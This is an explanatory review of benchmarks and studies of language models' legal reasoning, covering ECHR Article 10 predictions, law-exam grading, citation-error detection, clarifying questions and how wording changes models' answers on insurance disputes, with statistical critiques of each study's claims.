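4. Was it necessary in a democratic society? This includes whether it was proportionate to the aim.

If the answer to the first question is no, there is no violation. If there was an interference, a no to any of the other three questions means that the state violated Article 10.

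The researchers collected 30 judgments published from April 2025 onward because models in early experiments had memorized well-known older cases. They gave GPT-5.4 the facts and relevant national law as set out in the Court's judgment, plus a list of the precedents the Court had cited. GPT-5.4 had to write an assessment and predict whether there was a violation. The researchers tried three prompts. The first was a plain request for an assessment in line with the Court's standards, and the second, an expert prompt, spelled out the four steps. With the third, GPT-5.4 read the Court's official guide to Article 10 and worked out its own list of steps before writing the assessment.

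Three senior law students graded responses to 22 of the cases. For each case, they saw the Court's assessment next to responses to two of the prompts. They marked whether each step was present, then rated how comprehensive it was compared with the Court's version on a scale of 1 to 5, with 0 for a missing step. They graded only the model's visible assessment because OpenAI does not disclose the hidden reasoning.

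| Prompt | Steps present | Comprehensiveness | Right predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96% | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert | 100% | 4.45 | 77% |
| Official guide | 99% | 4.22 | 77% |
| Always "violation" | – | – | 77% |

GPT-5.4 could apply the four-step test without instructions. The expert prompt made its analyses more complete but did not improve its predictions. The model predicted 18 of the 22 outcomes correctly (82%) with the plain prompt and 17 (77%) with each of the other two. A program that always answered "violation" would also have got 17 right.

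The assessments were also well grounded in the facts. GPT-5.4 cited more than 80% of the factual paragraphs it was given that the Court relied on, and it never cited a paragraph that didn't exist. But it cited about 21 paragraphs per case, compared with about 13 for the Court, which suggests it was less good at telling which facts mattered.

The last step of the expert prompt, as printed in the paper, is backwards. It instructs the model to predict a violation if the interference was necessary and no violation if it was not. The error may be only in the paper. If the researchers did use this wording, GPT-5.4 seems not to have followed it, at least in the example they publish in full.

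### Sixty-one pages of printouts

That example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025). Tergek was in prison for membership of what the Turkish authorities call an armed terrorist organization. His wife posted him a letter with 61 pages printed from the internet. He said they contained physiotherapy exercises and material on real-estate management, which he was studying. The prison handed over her note and some pictures but kept the printouts. Its decision cited the general risks of letting prisoners have internet printouts, without discussing what was in these ones.

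The Court found no violation. It accepted that the prison had a legal basis because neither side disputed this. On the last step, it reasoned that checking large numbers of printouts could overwhelm prison staff, that printouts don't go through the checks that published books do, and that prisoners could get reading material in other ways.

GPT-5.4 predicted a violation with all three prompts. Its reasoning was that the authorities had in effect banned a whole category of documents without looking at the content or considering a milder measure, such as removing problematic pages. In response to the expert prompt, it wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the interference unlawful, but it continued to the other steps.

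The researchers criticize this response for being vague about lawfulness, since the Court always reaches a firm conclusion, and for relying on a Turkish judge's ruling in Tergek's favor. They also think it missed the Court's practical understanding that prisons need a workable system. They acknowledge that the model could not have known that the parties agreed about the legal basis. (They add that Turkey's Constitutional Court overturned the judge's ruling, but the facts don't bear this out. That ruling concerned an earlier letter, and Tergek received its contents.)

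The study does not mention that the judges split four to three. The three dissenters had "serious doubts" about the ban's legal basis, but they too went on to the necessity step without settling this. They objected that the ban covered every printout regardless of content and made no exception for education, health or rehabilitation. They would have found a violation, for reasons much like GPT-5.4's.

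Legal commentators also questioned the majority's decision. Völkerrechtsblog's *Blanket Bans behind Bars* (2025) called it a "troubling departure" from the Court's earlier case law. In September 2025, a panel sent the case to the Court's highest formation for a new decision, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Referral of Tergek v. Türkiye to the Grand Chamber* (2025). The judgment that supplied both the "right" answer and the reference reasoning therefore never became final.

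GPT-5.4's analysis was still incomplete, because none of its three responses discussed the burden on prison staff, which was central to the majority's decision and appeared in the facts the model received. The dissenters accepted that this burden was relevant and explained why it was not enough. Their opinion would be a fairer standard for a response that predicts a violation, because it argues thoroughly for that result. Graders who compare such a response only with the majority's reasons may mark it down for disagreeing as well as for what it leaves out.

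### How much a correlation of 0.08 can rule out

To test whether better reasoning went with better predictions, the researchers pooled 60 sets of grades. Responses that predicted the Court's decision correctly averaged 4.27 for comprehensiveness, and those that predicted it incorrectly averaged 4.20. The correlation between comprehensiveness and a correct prediction was 0.08, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers conclude that reasoning quality carries "essentially no signal" about whether the prediction matches the decision.

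A correlation from 60 observations is only a rough estimate. The usual way to get a 95% confidence interval is to transform the correlation, add and subtract a margin that depends on the number of observations, and transform the results back:

$$\operatorname{artanh}(0.08) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{60 - 3}} \approx 0.08 \pm 0.26$$

This gives an interval from about −0.18 to 0.33, so the data are compatible with no relationship, a weak negative one, or a moderate positive one.

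Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes 60 independent observations. The grades come from 22 cases, and responses to the same case share the same facts and correct answer. Some responses were also graded twice. The students made 30 comparisons of two responses each, but when a case came up again with a different pair of prompts, at least one of its responses was a repeat. The 60 sets of grades therefore cover at most 52 different responses. If the grades were only as informative as 22 independent observations, the interval would run from about −0.35 to 0.49.

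The number of wrong predictions is even smaller. The plain prompt led to four mistakes and each of the others to five, and the researchers report that no two prompts differed on more than one case, so all the mistakes were on the same five cases. Comparing good and bad predictions therefore means comparing those five cases with the other 17.

They may even be the five cases in which the Court found no violation. The researchers report that GPT-5.4 was biased toward predicting violations, as in *Tergek*. If it predicted a violation every time with the expert and guide prompts, it was right only when the Court had found one. The correlation would then show only whether GPT-5.4 wrote fuller analyses in those cases, not whether fuller analyses lead to better predictions.

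The grades are also limited because most were 4 or 5, and it is hard to detect the effect of something that barely varies. For example, a study of whether revision helps students pass an exam would find little if they had all revised for about the same number of hours.

Inconsistent grading also makes correlations look smaller than they are. If a share *q* of the variation in the grades reflects real differences between responses and the rest is random, the expected correlation is:

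$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{q}$$

If *q* were 0.25, a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.2. The study doesn't report *q*, but it was probably low, because the students' exact scores agreed only slightly more than chance would predict.

So the study does not show a link between comprehensive reasoning and correct predictions, but it does not rule one out. A study would need about 194 independent cases, and a more even mix of outcomes, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.2.

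The researchers' advice not to use accuracy as a proxy for reasoning quality is still sound, and their table supports it better than the correlation does. GPT-5.4, which wrote a four-step analysis with references to the facts, had practically the same accuracy as a baseline that always answers "violation" and does no analysis. But the unbalanced set of cases contributed to this result as much as the decision to score answers did. If half the cases had ended without a violation, the baseline would have scored 50%, and accuracy might have shown whether GPT-5.4 could distinguish violations from non-violations.

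### Why one study found a link and the other did not

The two studies measure different things and call both of them reasoning quality.

| | LEGIT | Article 10 study |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasoning means | Covering the court's issues and reaching its conclusions on them | Discussing each step as fully as the Court did |
| Cases graded | 300 | 22 |
| Models | 12, from weak to strong | GPT-5.4 |
| Grader for the main results | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Three law students |
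| Right outcomes | 55% for the top-scoring model | 77% to 82% |
| Cases that depend on a judge's discretion | Removed as far as possible | Not removed |

Most of the points LEGIT gives for issues go to conclusions that match the court's, and those conclusions largely determine the court's order. For example, if the beneficiaries haven't proved that the cause of death was external, the insurer doesn't have to pay. If the students had marked whether GPT-5.4 answered each of the four Article 10 questions as the Court did, they too would have been scoring conclusions that largely determine the outcome. A model that matched the Court on all four would predict the right outcome unless it contradicted itself.

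The students marked how fully GPT-5.4 discussed each step, but a full discussion can end in either conclusion. A lawyer could write five excellent pages on either side of whether the ban on printouts was necessary. The closest measure to comprehensiveness in LEGIT is coverage of the issues, which also did not guarantee a correct prediction of the court's order. Gemini 2.5 Flash covered six of seven issues in the builder's case but got the order wrong, and the trained copy of Gemma predicted more orders correctly while covering fewer issues. The two studies are compatible on this point, since covering the relevant issues is less useful for predicting a result than deciding the disputed points correctly.

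The type of case probably also matters. Lee and colleagues tried to keep only disputes with one legally correct result, so good reasoning is more likely to lead to the court's answer. But deciding whether a restriction is "necessary in a democratic society" requires weighing interests, and in *Tergek* seven judges with the same case file split almost evenly. Even a model that reasoned perfectly could not reliably predict the outcome in such a case.

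## Law exams and blind grading by experts

Law professors set exam questions to test reasoning and often write model answers to them, so researchers can get reference reasoning from exams without having to extract it from court judgments. Many exams also combine multiple-choice and written questions on the same subject, which lets researchers check whether the AI models that pick the right options also write good answers.

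### Zurich law exams in two formats

*LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2026) draws on 340 exams from 116 courses at the University of Zurich. It has 7,537 questions in English and German, 2,841 open and 4,696 multiple-choice. The open questions come with reference answers and guidance on the expected reasoning, such as spotting the issue, recalling the rule or applying it.

In one open question, A and B, who live in Switzerland, sign a contract with C, who lives in France. Under the contract, disputes go to "arbitration in Switzerland" or to the French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A. Does the Swiss Private International Law Act (PILA) determine whether the arbitration clause is valid?

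The reference answer applies Article 176 of the PILA. The arbitration must have its seat in Switzerland, which is doubtful because the clause names no specific place. At least one party must also live outside Switzerland, and Switzerland's highest court counted only the parties to the proceedings. Those parties, A and B, both live in Switzerland, so the PILA does not apply.

One model wrongly answered that it does apply and relied on Article 193, which doesn't deal with this question. It got 0.2 out of 1. With only the yes or no scored, the model would have got 0, and a coin toss would have averaged 0.5. The written answer shows that the model went wrong by discussing which law governs the clause and never considering where A and B live.

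The reference answer is also out of date. Since a 2021 reform, the condition in Article 176 has depended on the parties to the arbitration agreement, so C's home in France would now satisfy it. The model's conclusion may therefore be right today, although its reasons are still wrong. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that changes in the law may have made some of their answers outdated.

Three language models grade each open answer against the reference, and the lowest mark counts. The table compares these marks with accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions.

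| Model | Open questions (average mark out of 100) | Four options (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.2 | 62.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 62.8 | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 54.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.6 | 48.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.6 | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.3 | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.3 | 28.2% |
| Phi-4 | 38.5 | 40.7% |

The open-question and multiple-choice rankings differ, mostly below the top. Phi-4 scored lowest of these eight models on the open questions but beat Gemma by almost 11 points at multiple choice, where Gemma did little better than random guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second on the open questions with 67.4 but fell behind Claude 4.5 Sonnet on the four-option questions. Twelve models took both the open questions and a harder test with 16 options, and their two rankings have a correlation of about 0.7, which is too low for one format to replace the other.

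Some of the disagreement may come from a token limit rather than anything to do with law. Fan and colleagues limited reasoning models to 8,192 tokens for their hidden reasoning and their answer together, so a model that reasoned at length may have had few tokens left for its answer. This could explain why GPT-5-nano scored 27.3 on the open questions when the older GPT-4.1-nano scored 43.7, and why a preview of Gemini 3 Pro finished 12 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

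Fan and colleagues write that models notably struggle with open questions. The scores can't show that open questions are the harder format, because the average mark of 70 on open questions and the 63% accuracy on multiple-choice questions are on different scales. The paper also has little data on human performance. On 30 four-option questions, a bachelor's student got 60% and a lawyer with doctoral-level training got 80%. With so few questions, the lawyer's true accuracy could be from about 63% to 90%. Fan and colleagues chose not to compare models with humans on open questions, partly because students under time pressure write short answers, which the automatic graders mark less reliably.

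### Four options or thirty-two

LEXam's multiple-choice questions list several statements, and each answer option is one combination of correct and incorrect statements. Five statements have 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations. Fan and colleagues tested seven models on 385 five-statement questions, with 4, 8, 16 or all 32 combinations as answer options.

| | 4 options | 8 options | 16 options | 32 options |
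|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9% | 48.6% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.6% | 36.1% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.7% | 36.4% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| Blind guess | 25.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

They take the results as a sign that models rely on misleading cues and guesswork. But a model could show the same fall while judging the statements equally well every time. With all 32 combinations on offer, it has to judge all five statements correctly. If it judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, Gemini's score implies:

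$$p^5 = 0.356 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.81$$

With fewer options, the same model can often recover from a mistake, because the combination it arrived at may not be on the list and the closest option is often the right one. A model that judges 81% of statements correctly and always picks the closest option would score about 71%, 56%, 44% and 36% on the four tests, very near Gemini's actual results. The calculation fits some other models less well. Based on DeepSeek-V3's 32-option score, it gives 52% with four options, but the model scored 59%.

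So Gemini's falling accuracy shows that a model can pick the right option from a short list without judging every statement correctly, but it isn't good evidence of fragile reasoning. Gemini picked the right option from a list of four 69% of the time but got all five statements right only about 36% of the time. The number of options also affects the ranking. DeepSeek-V3 came third of the seven models with four options and last with 32.

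### Passing the test and failing the judgment

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment in an invented case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model, on the 2025 exam. The models had the same time limits as the human candidates but could also search legal commentary and past rulings. The exam's official jury marked their judgments. To pass, a candidate must score 50 points out of 100 without making any fundamental errors.

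| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge test** | 74% | 40% | 70% |
| **Judgment, total (out of 100)** | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| Structure (20) | 18 | 10 | 1 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Logic (10) | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Language (10) | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Claude's 40% on the knowledge test is misleadingly low. Its provider limits how many requests a user can send, so it answered only 30 of the 50 questions in time, 20 of them correctly. (The paper's conclusion says that all three models scored between 70 and 74, which overlooks this.)

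All three judgments failed, and the jury would have disqualified them for fundamental errors regardless of how many points they earned. The jury found Claude's decision largely correct, but in its reasons Claude misapplied some provisions and cited others that don't exist. A test that scored only the decision would probably have marked the judgment correct.

GPT-4.1 wrote the most professional-looking judgment, but the jury found that it had "invented a problem not present in the case" and supported its reasoning with irrelevant rulings. Some models scored zero for legal provisions because they wrote nothing the jury could mark. Bielik, for example, mostly repeated provisions already in the exam paper without interpreting them.

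The models had trouble mainly with applying the law. In a separate test on 101 cases, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees with about 98% accuracy. But the written exam had only one case, and each model attempted it once, so the exact scores mean little.

The jury also seems to have known that it was marking machine-written texts, which may have made it stricter. In the 2024 study *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI*, lawyers and law students rated a document as more correct when it was labeled as human-written. Such a bias might lower a model's score by a few points, but it can't explain citations of articles that don't exist. GPT-4o, as an automatic grader, gave the same three judgments between 85 and 90 points.

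Karp and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier research on Brazil's bar exam. Models passed the multiple-choice stage, but legal specialists judged their written petitions incomplete, incoherent or procedurally deficient.

### Indian and Greek exams

*Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) tested models on Indian exams for law school admission, for judicial posts and for Advocates-on-Record, the only lawyers who may file cases in India's Supreme Court. On the multiple-choice papers, the strongest models often matched or beat the top human candidates. Practicing lawyers graded the long answers for three papers from the 2023 Advocate-on-Record exam, comparing responses in pairs without knowing who had written them, and no model beat the best human candidate.

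This result is much milder than the Polish one, because a model can write a good answer and still score below the country's best candidate. It still suggests that the models' advantage at multiple choice doesn't carry over to long answers. Since the graders didn't know which answers came from models, prejudice against AI is also a less likely explanation here than in Poland.

*GreekBarBench* (2025) uses questions from the Greek bar exam, in which candidates may consult the legal codes and must cite the articles they rely on. It scores each answer separately for its use of the facts, its cited articles and its analysis. These scores are more informative than LEXam's single mark because an answer that cites the right article but never explains why the facts satisfy it would lose points only for analysis. The best models scored above the human experts' average but below the top 5%.

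Human candidates have to search the codes for the articles they cite, whereas GreekBarBench gives models a selection that contains the relevant articles and some irrelevant ones. *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026) later tested this search by having systems find the right articles among 6,308.

### Professors who preferred AI answers

American law professors judged AI answers far more favorably. For *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (2026), Salinas, Frieders and colleagues recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 law schools. The professors contributed questions like those first-year students ask in office hours, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor answered ten questions written by others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM each answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the course textbook.

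The professors then read pairs of answers without being told who or what had written them, and chose the one they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers. They could also flag an answer as harmful to learning, for example because it would mislead the student. They made 2,918 comparisons.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | NotebookLM | Professors (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred when a professor's answer met an AI answer | 75.9% | 74.8% | 24.7% |
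| Flagged as harmful | 3.4% | 3.6% | 12.1% |

The professors' results varied widely around the averages. The best professor won 51% of comparisons with the models and the worst won 3%. Judges flagged 1% of one professor's answers as harmful and almost 40% of another's. The models were therefore about as good as the best professors and much better than the typical one.

A quarter of the questions were hypotheticals, which ask how the law applies to new facts and so most resemble a written exam. Gemini won 74.2% of comparisons on these and 77.2% on questions about the content of a case or statute, so its advantage extended beyond recalling the law.

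The blinding was imperfect. Salinas and colleagues kept words of praise and encouragement in the answers because professors also used them. Such words are common in AI answers, so a professor could sometimes have guessed which answer came from a model. The 16 participants also appear to be co-authors of the paper, which could matter if they recognized the AI answers and hoped for a striking result.

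Salinas and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick, another language model, compare the newer models' answers, which no professor judged. Llama ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and GPT-5.4 second, and placed every AI system above the human professors.

### A three-minute answer and a two-hour judgment

The American professors and the Polish jury were marking very different work. The professors aimed to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer, without research, and the models had instructions to write answers of similar length, ideally about 90 words. A 90-word explanation of a contract rule leaves little room for the mistakes that made the Polish judgments fail, such as citing the wrong provisions or basing an argument on a problem the case didn't raise.

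The measures also differ, since a preference only ranks one answer above another, while an exam has a pass mark. If the Polish jury had only compared GPT-4.1's judgment with Bielik's, GPT-4.1 would presumably have won every time, but both models failed. Similarly, winning 75% of comparisons with answers professors wrote in three minutes doesn't show how the models would do against an answer a professor had researched for an hour.

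The choice of models probably contributed too. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 both came out in spring 2025, but only Gemini reasons at length before it answers, and it scored about 10 points higher on LEXam's open questions. But Nagl and colleagues found that even the strongest systems of 2026 sometimes struggle to apply rules to facts in German law.

The effect of jurisdiction is harder to assess. American contract law is a standard first-year subject with a huge literature in English, while Polish procurement law is a specialty in a smaller language. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on LEXam's 32-option questions also suggest that language matters, with 49.6% in English and 27.6% in German. But the German questions aren't translations of the English ones, and more of them may concern Swiss law, on which the models did worse. LEXam and the Polish exam show how much the choice of model matters, because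 each gave several models the same questions. However, none of these studies isolated the effect of jurisdiction, task length, or asking for a preference instead of a mark, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the gap between the American and Polish results.

### What a preference says about reasoning

A professor who chooses between two answers has read the reasons as well as the conclusion, so a preference is better evidence about written reasoning than a matching label. Comparing answers also works for questions without a single right answer. Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor and co-author, says in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* that two opposing arguments can both be good. LEXam's graders accept arguments in either direction where the reference answer marks a point as open. On other points, they are generally instructed to penalize departures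 from the reference answer unless they are certain that the departure is legally correct and relevant.

But a preference doesn't show which part of an answer persuaded the professor, or whether every step was right. Longer answers, for example, won more often. Salinas and colleagues checked whether style could explain the models' success by predicting each result from length, structure, confidence of tone and four other features of the wording. The models won more often than these features predicted, which suggests that the professors also liked the content, but not that they checked it. The Polish jury was also impressed by the models' judgments at first, and found the faults only on closer reading.

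Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors agreed with each other enough to show a shared professional standard. For hypotheticals, the evidence for this is thin. Suppose every professor independently had a 74.2% chance of preferring Gemini's answer to a colleague's. Two professors would then agree whenever both chose Gemini or both chose the colleague:

$$0.742^2 + 0.258^2 \approx 0.62$$

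The observed agreement on hypotheticals was about 0.65, barely higher. On questions about the purpose or effects of a rule, it was about 0.77, which is much better evidence of a common standard. The professors clearly liked Gemini's answers to both kinds of question, but they may have had quite different reasons for liking its answers to the hypotheticals, which depend most on applying law to facts.

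## Tests of citations, missing facts and unsettled questions

The Polish jury objected to citations of provisions that don't exist. Anyone with access to the statutes can catch that mistake by looking up the cited provision. It's harder to catch a citation of a real law or case that doesn't support the claim, because someone has to read the source and compare the two.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

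*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a model states that the losing party has 30 days to appeal and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the US Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. The rule is real and relevant, but the claim is too broad, because the rule's 30-day limit is for civil cases and the limit is 60 days when the federal government is a party.

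Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the citation errors in American court filings into five types.

| Type | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists |
| Mismatched case name | The name belongs to one case and the reference to another |
| Incorrect page | The case is right, but the cited page does not support the claim |
| Misquotation | The quoted words do not appear in the case |
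| Misrepresentation | The case exists but does not support the claim |

Researchers had eight ChatGPT models draft court documents, then counted the citations that matched no case or had a mismatched case name. The rate of these errors fell from about 25% with early models to 1.2% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, but was 6.6% with GPT-5.1. The true error rates are probably higher, because the count leaves out real cases cited for claims they don't support.

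They also planted errors in excerpts from real briefs to see whether models could find them. GPT-5, which could search legal databases, caught 84.4% of the errors, with an F1 of 0.55. Those two figures imply its precision:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{0.55 \times 0.844}{2 \times 0.844 - 0.55} \approx 0.41$$

About six in ten of its alarms were therefore false according to the labels. Some of these may have been right, because the system also found real errors in other briefs that lawyers had filed before language models were available. It caught 95% of misquotations and 83% of misrepresentations, but only 53% of wrong page numbers. Liu and colleagues say some of the failures occurred because page numbers are hard to get from free sources.

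*Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) removed that obstacle by giving models the text of the cited page. Verma took real citations from US court opinions and briefs and either substituted a different case or changed only the page number. The models had to say whether the citation supported the claim and explain why. The table shows five of the 14 configurations.

| Model | Wrong case caught (opinions) | Wrong page caught (opinions) | Sound citations rejected (opinions) | Wrong page caught (briefs) | Sound citations rejected (briefs) |
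|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 61% | 35% | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 100% | 60% | 13% | 82% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 56% | 11% | 83% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 44% | 8% | 65% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 37% | 4% | 54% | 5% |

Suppose a brief has 50 citations, five of them to the wrong page. At these rates, Gemini 3.1 Pro would catch about four of the five errors and wrongly reject about five of the 45 correct citations. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about three errors and wrongly reject two correct citations. GPT-4o would catch four errors but wrongly reject 23 correct citations, so a lawyer would have to recheck about half the citations in the brief.

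In one example, a court quotes page 364 of an earlier case for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the page number to 371, a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a sentence that does not appear on page 371. It gave an invented justification of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. Where the missed citation included a quotation, the quoted words were absent from the cited page 92% of the time, so a plain text search would have caught most of those errors.

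Three legal analysts checked a small sample of the labels and agreed with 84% to 88% of them, so some of the substituted pages may support the claim. Verma works for Bloomberg, which competes with Thomson Reuters in selling legal research tools.

Verma's test scores yes-or-no answers, so it is also a form of label matching, applied to one step in a legal argument. The invented sentences are in the explanations, so the scores alone would not have revealed them. Even a sound citation shows only that the source supports the stated rule, not that the rule fits the facts of the case.

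Some benchmarks use a language model to check citations. *Pub-LawBench* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a database to check whether a cited provision exists and GPT-4o to judge whether it applies. It multiplies the two scores, so an invented provision always gets zero. Verma's results for GPT-4o are a reason for caution about the applicability score, though Verma's task was different.

### How CoCoBench classifies citation failures

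Thomson Reuters sells the legal database Westlaw and the AI system CoCounsel Legal. It built CoCoBench to test CoCounsel on longer assignments, such as reading an antitrust complaint and writing a memo to the client about possible defenses. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026), by the company's vice president for CoCounsel's reliability, lists the categories that CoCoBench uses for claims and their sources. The examples below are invented and use the nerve center rule from *Hertz*.

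| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Properly supported | The memo states the rule and cites *Hertz* |
| No citation | The memo states the rule without a source |
| Incorrect reasoning | The memo cites *Hertz* but concludes that the company belongs to the state where it sells the most |
| Fabricated authority | The memo cites a case that does not exist |
| Misattribution | The memo states the rule correctly but cites *Mottley*, which is about when a case arises under federal law |

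CoCoBench also grades how serious a misattribution is. Citing a passage that partly supports a reasonable inference is a milder failure than citing one when the real support is in a different authority, as in the *Mottley* example. The distinction is useful because the *Mottley* memo has the law right and can be fixed by changing the citation, while the memo with incorrect reasoning needs a new conclusion.

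CoCoBench examines written reasoning more directly than Verma's test does. Attorneys judge whether the claims are correct, the analysis is complete, and the document is readable and fit for professional use. According to Alexander's *Why Legal AI Needs a New Standard* (2026), the evaluation also covers the record of what the system cited as it worked and where it found those sources. This record can reveal a bad source behind a polished memo, but it doesn't establish that the source led the system to its conclusion.

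The post reports few results. On 50 tasks that would take a lawyer an estimated six hours each, CoCounsel finished in under eight minutes, and attorneys preferred its response to the expert-written reference on nearly 40%. Alexander doesn't say how many of the other responses were as good as the reference and how many were worse, or whether the attorneys knew which response came from CoCounsel. The post also gives no rate for any type of citation failure. Alexander concludes that this kind of evaluation changes the leaderboard, but gives no scores for competing products.

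### Questions with a fact left out

Benchmarks usually supply every relevant fact, but clients often leave some out. Someone who asks what penalty they face for speeding on a Singapore expressway may not mention their vehicle, their speed or their existing demerit points, and the answer depends on all three. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, uses this example to introduce SG-LegalClarify. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, built the benchmark with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and announced it in November 2026.

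Legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions on Singapore law and left decisive facts out of 760 of them. Each of the 760 also has a complete version, which brings the total to 1,860 scenarios. A model can ask a simulated user questions before it answers. Three LLM judges then score the response against an expert-written rubric that covers the four IRAC steps.

| Share of mandatory criteria met | Without web search | With web search |
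|---|---|---|
| Best of 19 models | 69.8% | 77.8% |
| Average of 19 models | 53.8% | 63.0% |

Sehwag reports separately whether models asked for clarification. They asked a question in about 61% of the scenarios with missing facts and in about 28% of the complete ones, where no question was needed, so they had some ability to tell the difference. But their questions covered an average of only 39% of the missing facts.

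Even when models with web search asked for every missing fact, they reached the right conclusion in only 55.6% of trials. They reached a wrong one in 32.1% and gave no conclusion in the rest. Sehwag doesn't report how often models were right when they had the same facts from the start, so we can't tell whether they lost track during the conversation or would have failed anyway. Poor knowledge of the law probably explains many of the mistakes, since models with web search met only 56.5% of the criteria for recalling the right rule.

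The rubric scores written reasoning as well as outcomes, and the clarifying questions give evidence of whether the model can identify the decisive fact itself. Tests that change a decisive fact show only whether a model responds to it. A model that asks about demerit points evidently treats them as relevant, although it could have learned to ask drivers the usual questions without learning the rule.

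A lawyer missing a fact could reasonably ask for it or give a conditional answer, such as one setting out the penalty for each type of vehicle and range of speeds. Sehwag doesn't explain how the benchmark treats conditional answers, and it may count them as failures to ask. Outside researchers could not check this when the benchmark was announced, because Scale AI had only promised to release part of it.

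### Questions without a settled answer

LegalBench leaves out questions on which reasonable lawyers differ, but courts have to decide them. One question in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* was whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under a contractor's insurance policy. American judges often answer such questions by asking how ordinary speakers would understand the word, and one of the judges, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) objects that this assumes there is one correct answer.

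Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes of this kind. In one, Steve's policy covers damage to "car accessories", and the question is whether that includes a GPS device damaged in his car in an accident. For each dispute, the researchers asked the question in nine ways without changing the facts. They changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", asked whether Steve was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, and swapped the order of two options.

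In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model's answer changed with at least one of the nine wordings. Some models were still more consistent than others. The table shows how many of the 138 disputes had a model giving its more common answer to five, six, seven, eight or all nine wordings, alongside the numbers expected from tossing a coin.

| | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
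|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 9 | 57 | 63 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 | 33 | 78 | 2 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 68 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 |

GPT-4 gave the same answer to at least eight of the nine wordings in 68 disputes, while coin flips would have done so in about five. One wording asks whether the model disagrees that Steve is *not* covered, which the researchers admit is hard for people too. Nobody put all nine wordings to the same people, so we don't know how consistent people would be. Still, a lawyer could usually have got the answer they wanted from GPT-4 by trying different wordings.

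The researchers also compared the models with more than 1,300 people, about 30 for each dispute. With the plain yes-or-no wording, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in the share of people who thought the policyholder was covered (an *R²* of 0.60), the most of any model. No model could have reached 100%, because a share near one half based on 30 people has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. Predictions based on GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority view in 83% of disputes, while always predicting "covered" would have matched it in 61%.

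In one case where GPT-4 and people disagreed, Belinda fills a bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures, and the tub cracks. Her policy covers "Escape of Water" from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people did, presumably because paint isn't water. However, GPT-4 was prompted to consider how people would understand "internal source". A bathtub is arguably an internal source, so GPT-4 may have answered only that narrower question.

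Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that is wrong in one dispute in six is no use to a judge. They also discuss a study by Eric Martínez, who found a similar rate of agreement but concluded the opposite, that GPT-4 tracks ordinary people at least as well as courts do. Martínez's comparison is more relevant for a judge who would otherwise rely on intuition, but it doesn't help with the problem of wording.

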